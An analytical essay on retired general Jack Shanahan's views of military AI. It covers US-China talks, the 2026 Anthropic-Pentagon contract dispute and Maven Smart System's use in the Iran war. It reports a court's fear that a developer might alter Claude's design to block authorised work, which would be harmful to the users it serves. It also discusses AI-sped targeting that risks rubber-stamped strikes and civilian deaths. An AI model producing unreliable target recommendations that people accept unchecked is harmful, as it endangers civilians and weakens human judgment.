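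Shanahan has since joined a project that is trying to turn these concerns into rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), it grew out of an April 2025 workshop, which concluded that no existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of AI in military systems, "much less for NC3". Shanahan sits on the project's executive committee, which first met on 13 November 2025. The committee checks the project's research priorities, tests its assumptions and connects it with senior officials, according to the institute's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026). Final recommendations are due by late 2026. The institute now says that AI integration into NC3 is "accelerating across multiple states", a stronger claim than Shanahan made in 2025.

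### Race and arms race

Shanahan's dislike of arms-race language goes back to his time in office. At Georgetown he said he did not use "arms control" for AI, because AI is "largely a commercial technology", and that he preferred to start with international rules and norms. Breaking Defense observed that norms do not bind the United States the way formal arms control does, so this preference also suited the Pentagon.

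In retirement Shanahan worried more about how the United States and China saw each other. He told the senators in 2023 that leaders in both countries were convinced the other was rapidly developing military AI, and that exaggerated claims fed this suspicion. He warned that each might then rush out systems that were "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe", which he called a "race to the bottom". He challenged the arms-race narrative again in July 2025, on the Lawfare podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Shanahan, 2025).

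The strategist Colin Gray argued in 1980 that fast, unrestrained competition can sometimes be stable if it leaves a tolerable balance of power. In a footnote to the nuclear essay, Shanahan replied that this may apply to well-understood contests, such as the naval competitions of the late nineteenth century, but that nobody yet knows how well military AI performs. While a navy can count its rival's battleships, neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese military can be sure what the other's software would do in a war, and each may assume the worst.

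Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing reaches a similar conclusion in *Beyond the AI Race*. She argues that talk of a race rewards speed over safety, and that when trust is low, one country may mistake the other's technical failure for a deliberate attack.

Many in American technology and politics disagree. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as writing that AI's "single greatest risk" is that China "wins global dominance". The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) warns that the contest is a "barely controlled" race between two superpowers, which seems a fair description. Shanahan himself denied that America had "lost" the race, asked for bigger bets on military AI and said that the country "cannot afford to slow down". His objection makes most sense as advice to compete hard without fielding a system merely because the other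 side might have one. A government that fears losing will find this advice hard to follow, and his own testimony gave senators reasons for that fear.

### Talks in Thailand

Around 2020, soon after retiring, Shanahan joined a Track 2 dialogue (talks between non-governmental experts) with China. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) is a rare account of it. When he arrived, the two groups were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said they had been "talking past each other" because the Chinese side defined such weapons differently. For example, the Chinese term for what the Americans called a "system" might be translated as "platform". The two sides saw how much their definitions differed only after they wrote them down.

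The experts also acted out crises between invented countries. In one, a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation unless the state had already done a great deal to set safety standards and show how its systems worked. A former senior US official who took part said this had persuaded the Chinese experts to move from broad principles to detail.

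The group then turned to testing. The American side hoped to finalise proposed standards at the meeting in Thailand in May 2024. These included rules for investigating an accident and for keeping the weapon involved out of service until its owner had fixed the fault. The participants also planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. The talks could be tense. In an earlier session a Chinese official had suggested a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected, asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The former US official thought the remark might have been a joke.

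Track 2 talks cannot commit a government to anything, but participants can work out terms and proposals that officials have no time for and that governments can later adopt or disown. The American experts met Pentagon officials before the talks in Thailand and planned to brief them afterwards. One anonymous participant, who had an obvious interest in saying so, claimed that without Track 2 talks AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

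A separate dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua offers better evidence. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the dialogue's experts had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi adopted much the same position in November 2024, though this does not show that the experts caused them to do so. By contrast, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides had not agreed on its purpose beforehand.

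### Limits that both states might accept

Shanahan thinks the 2024 statement on nuclear launch is the most attainable limit. He considers a formal treaty on it unlikely in the near term, so he asks for clear public statements from the leaders of nuclear states and further talks at every level. He shows that even wording can be hard to keep, citing an American declaration on responsible military AI. The draft called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

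Critics doubt that such promises achieve much. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have handed the decision to a machine. Shanahan partly concedes this when he calls automated launch "relatively easy to proscribe". The indirect risks that worry him more are also harder to cover in an agreement, since China and the United States would both have to reveal which of their intelligence systems use AI.

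The sceptics' best argument is that an agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an army can change a drone's software overnight, so an inspection would reveal little about what the drone was running the next day. Some sceptics also distrust Beijing's motives. Shanahan opened a series on US-China relations for the podcast The Trajectory in May 2025, and the guests in the second episode, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, argued that trusting China on advanced AI is dangerous. They pointed to espionage in Western laboratories, considered tamper-proof chips as a way to verify an agreement, and said that slowing China's progress might be vital to safety. The former official in the Thailand talks also assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their ideas to reach Beijing.

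Shanahan says he "understands completely" why people are pessimistic and goes into each meeting "with my eyes wide open". A better defence of the talks is that some rules need little trust. No army wants a weapon that attacks the wrong thing, so China has its own reasons to test its systems and investigate accidents. A shared procedure for reporting accidents could help in a crisis even if neither side believed the other about anything else. It would not stop a government that had decided to cheat, and limits on what a weapon may do would still need a method of verification that nobody has yet devised.

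Governments have since taken up some of this. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump had rejected global regulation.

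### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In 2025 Shanahan endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. They want much stronger limits and call for an international halt to work on such systems.

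In his endorsement, Shanahan wrote that he was "skeptical" of the main claim, that the current path of AI would lead to human extinction, though he allowed that this "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". He also wrote that the authors' proposals for "global guardrails and risk mitigation" deserved "serious consideration", but did not say which ones. A reader quoted the endorsement in a comment under the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's post *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

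A person can reasonably doubt that a catastrophe will happen and still want precautions against it, and Shanahan had reasoned this way about nuclear command. But a halt would be full arms control, which he had resisted in 2019, and it would require the United States to slow down, which he had warned against in 2023. It would also require intrusive inspection, and the former official in the Thailand talks did not expect either country to let the other lead an inquiry into even a single weapons accident.

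## The Anthropic dispute and the war with Iran, 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon added Claude, Anthropic's large language model (LLM), to Maven Smart System and began running it on classified networks. The LLM let the military process five times as many targets a day, according to GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026). Eight months later the government was still using Claude in the war with Iran, although it had formally declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

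### Two limits and a deadline

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contract still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), whose account follows a later court opinion.

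Officials at the meeting threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, to designate the company a supply chain risk (which would keep it out of defence work), or to invoke the Defense Production Act. This Cold War law could give the military wider use of Claude without the company's consent. Amodei said the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. He refused on 26 February, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*. The Pentagon had offered new wording, but Anthropic said its "legalese" would let the military set the two limits aside at will.

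The next day President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, Defense One (2026) reported. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The government had previously used this power against Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order allowed the Pentagon to drop Claude, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms and criticising it in public (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

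On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would take it up (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

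Removing Claude took longer than Trump's tone had suggested. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Undersecretary Emil Michael said that by September about 90 percent of classified work had moved, including all of Maven's, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story Prensa Libre published in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

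### Why Shanahan sided with Anthropic

On 26 February, the day before the deadline, Shanahan posted that people might expect him to take the Pentagon's side, since he had been "square in the middle of Project Maven & Google". But he said he was sympathetic to Anthropic, more so than he had been to Google in 2018.

He pointed out that the government was already using Claude widely, including in classified settings, which made it hard to present Anthropic as unwilling to help the military. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the company had also applied to use LLMs in voice-controlled drone swarms.

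Shanahan called the two limits "reasonable". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, came close to agreeing when he wrote that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the limits would have mattered only if the Pentagon changed its mind, which is presumably why Anthropic wanted to keep them in writing.

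Shanahan also argued that LLMs were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons. In the passage that Marcus reprinted, he wrote that it was "ludicrous even to suggest" putting any current LLM in one. An LLM can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. An officer reading a draft report may catch the error, but a fully autonomous weapon can fire before anyone has a chance to. The argument is persuasive, but it supports only one of the two limits, the one on fully autonomous weapons, and only for models in their "current form". A more reliable LLM would make mass surveillance easier, so the case against that use has to rest on civil liberties.

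Finally, Shanahan thought that "everyone loses in the end" if the government targets Anthropic. At a CNAS panel on 10 March he called it short-sighted to exclude "one of the best" American AI companies from future government business, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). The evidence for this is mixed so far. Michael told Vincent that the change had "been great", that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude, and that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Michael is hardly neutral, but he is right on the last point. However, the department spent about seven months, most of them during a war, replacing software that worked.

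Shanahan was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google, probably because of differences between the two companies. Google's protesters wanted the company out of "warfare technology", and Google left Maven. Anthropic wanted to keep working with the military but insisted on two exceptions. It also argued its case in public, whereas Shanahan had complained in 2019 that Google would not discuss its work. One of Anthropic's objections was partly technical. Shanahan wrote that the company was "not trying to play cute here," and he had seen in Maven's early days how badly new software can fail in the field.

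### Who decides what "lawful" allows

The Pentagon answered that a supplier must not decide how the military operates. Parnell said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". A March statement quoted by Fortune (2026) said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". According to Platformer, Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic's terms to being told that the military could not use a certain aircraft for a mission.

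This is a good argument, because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but nobody elected Amodei. Commanders need to know before a battle what their software will do, and the contract left room for dispute over, for example, whether a drone counts as fully autonomous if it chooses its own target inside an area that a person has approved. An AI developer can also change a model's behaviour with each new version, which an aircraft maker cannot easily do to a jet it has already sold. That makes Katsas's concern about Claude's design more serious than Hegseth's comparison suggests.

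Amodei replied that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Under a ban on one category of weapon, a commander still decides which building to strike. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that the Pentagon had signed the original contract with the limits in it, so it was the Pentagon that was trying to change the terms. The Pentagon's principle justifies refusing such limits in future and buying elsewhere, but not treating Anthropic like Huawei.

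Ben Thompson, who writes the blog Stratechery, put the government's case more harshly. In Wiblin's summary, he argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, no government will tolerate a private company controlling it, so Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. That may be a fair prediction of how governments behave, but it is no reason to think the two limits were wrong.

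"All lawful uses" also rules out less than it seems to. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a discussion held more than three months into the war, Shanahan explained that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit lethal ones that use AI. The directive requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment and two senior reviews, one before a system's design and one before its fielding. These are real constraints, but the department set them itself and can rewrite them. Parnell described the Pentagon's intentions at the time, while Anthropic wanted a commitment.

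### Unready, but worth keeping?

Shanahan's position looks inconsistent. If LLMs were not ready for national security settings, the Pentagon was arguably right to remove Claude, whatever its motives.

Shanahan's warning that LLMs were not ready is mostly compatible with his objection to excluding Anthropic. The Pentagon was replacing Claude with other LLMs, and his warning applied to all of them, so the switch made nobody safer. Objecting to a company's exclusion is also a separate matter from whether its product belongs in a given system. Readiness depends on the task as well. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he seemed fairly relaxed about an LLM that helps somebody write an order, and much more worried about one that ranks targets or proposes courses of action.

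But Claude was already part of Maven Smart System, which supports targeting. Shanahan said he would have preferred a period of experiment first, and that he was "not convinced" anyone had independently evaluated such models before the military used them in combat. Applied consistently, that standard would have kept every LLM out of targeting until it passed an independent evaluation. Anthropic's narrower limits ruled out weapons that act without a person, but allowed Claude to help find and rank targets for a person to approve. The two sides were therefore not disputing one of the uses that most troubled Shanahan.

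### Google returns

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). This completed a reversal for Google, which in 2025 dropped its pledge not to build weapons and later agreed to classified military work on the kind of terms that Anthropic refused.

Some Google employees objected again. On the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, workers at Google and OpenAI backed him in an open letter, which warned that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Fortune (2026) reported that staff from both companies then supported Anthropic in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over its Pentagon deal. Similar pressure had helped to end Google's Maven contract in 2018, but it achieved much less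 in 2026, probably because each company knew that a rival would take any work it turned down. Shanahan had wanted Google to work with the Pentagon, and it resumed doing so without the two limits that he considered reasonable.

### Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven Smart System. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke alongside Shanahan at the Council on Foreign Relations, put the total at over 13,000 strikes in about 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven.

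Shanahan told the Council that Maven Smart System draws on 170 sources of information. Its core is still the computer vision of the early project. Other software combines the results, and he thought it was "a fair question" how much of that is AI and how much is conventional data matching. An LLM such as Claude helps staff get through far more material and, Feldstein said, helps them put together target packages for people to approve.

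A commander, usually a three-star officer, then decides whether to strike. Staff vet "deliberate" targets ahead of time. A "dynamic" target, such as someone coming out of a bunker, may go from discovery to decision in under ten minutes.

Shanahan doubted that this approval would always mean much. In every American war, he said, commanders work through their planned targets in about two weeks and then start demanding more. If AI can keep supplying targets, staff may end up "rubber-stamping" its suggestions. Feldstein estimated that 1,000 strikes in a day leaves about seventy seconds for each decision. That assumes staff make one decision at a time. The real reviews may have been longer, because several teams can work at once and planners had probably vetted many targets before the war.

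Shanahan also questioned the purpose of hitting so many targets. "Maybe you only need to hit ten targets," he said, if those ten would bring down the regime. Later events support him. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region.

He was also angry that the Pentagon, in its AI strategy memo of January 2026, promised to use only frontier models that provide "objective truth". He said no frontier model can do that, and he took the promise as a sign that whoever wrote it misunderstood the technology. He liked about 80 percent of the memo, but complained that it confused responsible AI, the subject of the principles he had helped to introduce, with diversity policy. Because of the publicity about speed, his Chinese counterparts in the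 Track 2 talks kept hearing about American AI in Iran and assumed that the United States would use it everywhere, even in its nuclear forces.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations.

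Shanahan did not think AI was the root cause. He admitted that he had few facts and was relying on instinct from 36 years in uniform. He guessed that the site was an old entry in a target database, listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that a school had since moved in. Newer images might have looked so much like the old ones that people missed the change. He thought AI might prevent such mistakes in future by flagging sources like Google Maps that showed a school there.

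News reports have since blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence fits Shanahan's guess better than reliance on AI does, but both explanations may be true. A stale database entry is a human error, and it is more likely to go uncorrected when staff must get through a thousand targets a day, a pace the software made possible. Feldstein thought people had been inclined to accept the information in front of them, whoever made the original mistake. As Maven's first director, Shanahan has some reason to think well of it, though much of what he said that day was critical.

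Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. An AI tool that copies existing practice can "speed up that type of error". Software that checks a target against a public map sounds feasible, but Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

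### Whether Maven has spared civilians

Maven's supporters have argued since 2018 that better detection would reduce civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that it had done so or made targeting more accurate. The Intercept published the investigation with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths in war.

A rise in deaths after the military adopted AI does not show that AI caused the rise. Suppose an air force kills 10 civilians in 100 strikes one year and 20 in 400 strikes the next, after it installs new software. Deaths have doubled even though each strike kills half as many civilians on average. The fighting may also have moved from open country into towns. A researcher would need to know which strikes used the software and compare them with similar strikes that did not to isolate its effect. That is difficult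 because, as Shabibi reports, the military fielded many of these systems years before the public knew of them.

Fewer deaths per strike would not clear Maven of blame either. If the software is the reason there were 400 strikes instead of 100, the ten extra deaths count against it.

The strike near Barisha, Syria, shows how an accurate detector can contribute to harm. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat, a father of five, said they were driving home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

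The detector correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who had to judge who was inside were in the middle of a raid. If the software had missed the vehicle too, the men might have reached home. Shanahan had left Maven ten months earlier and was running the JAIC, so he was not responsible for how the military used it that night. But the first detectors, which Maven fielded under him, also left that judgement to people.

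Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations that any review of the war "must" compare the performance of people alone, machines alone and the two together. He suspected that the military sometimes holds machines to a higher standard than people, and said that only real data could show where the standard should be. The Pentagon holds much of that data. It has not released the findings of its Minab inquiry, and it never released the results of its second review of the Barisha strike.
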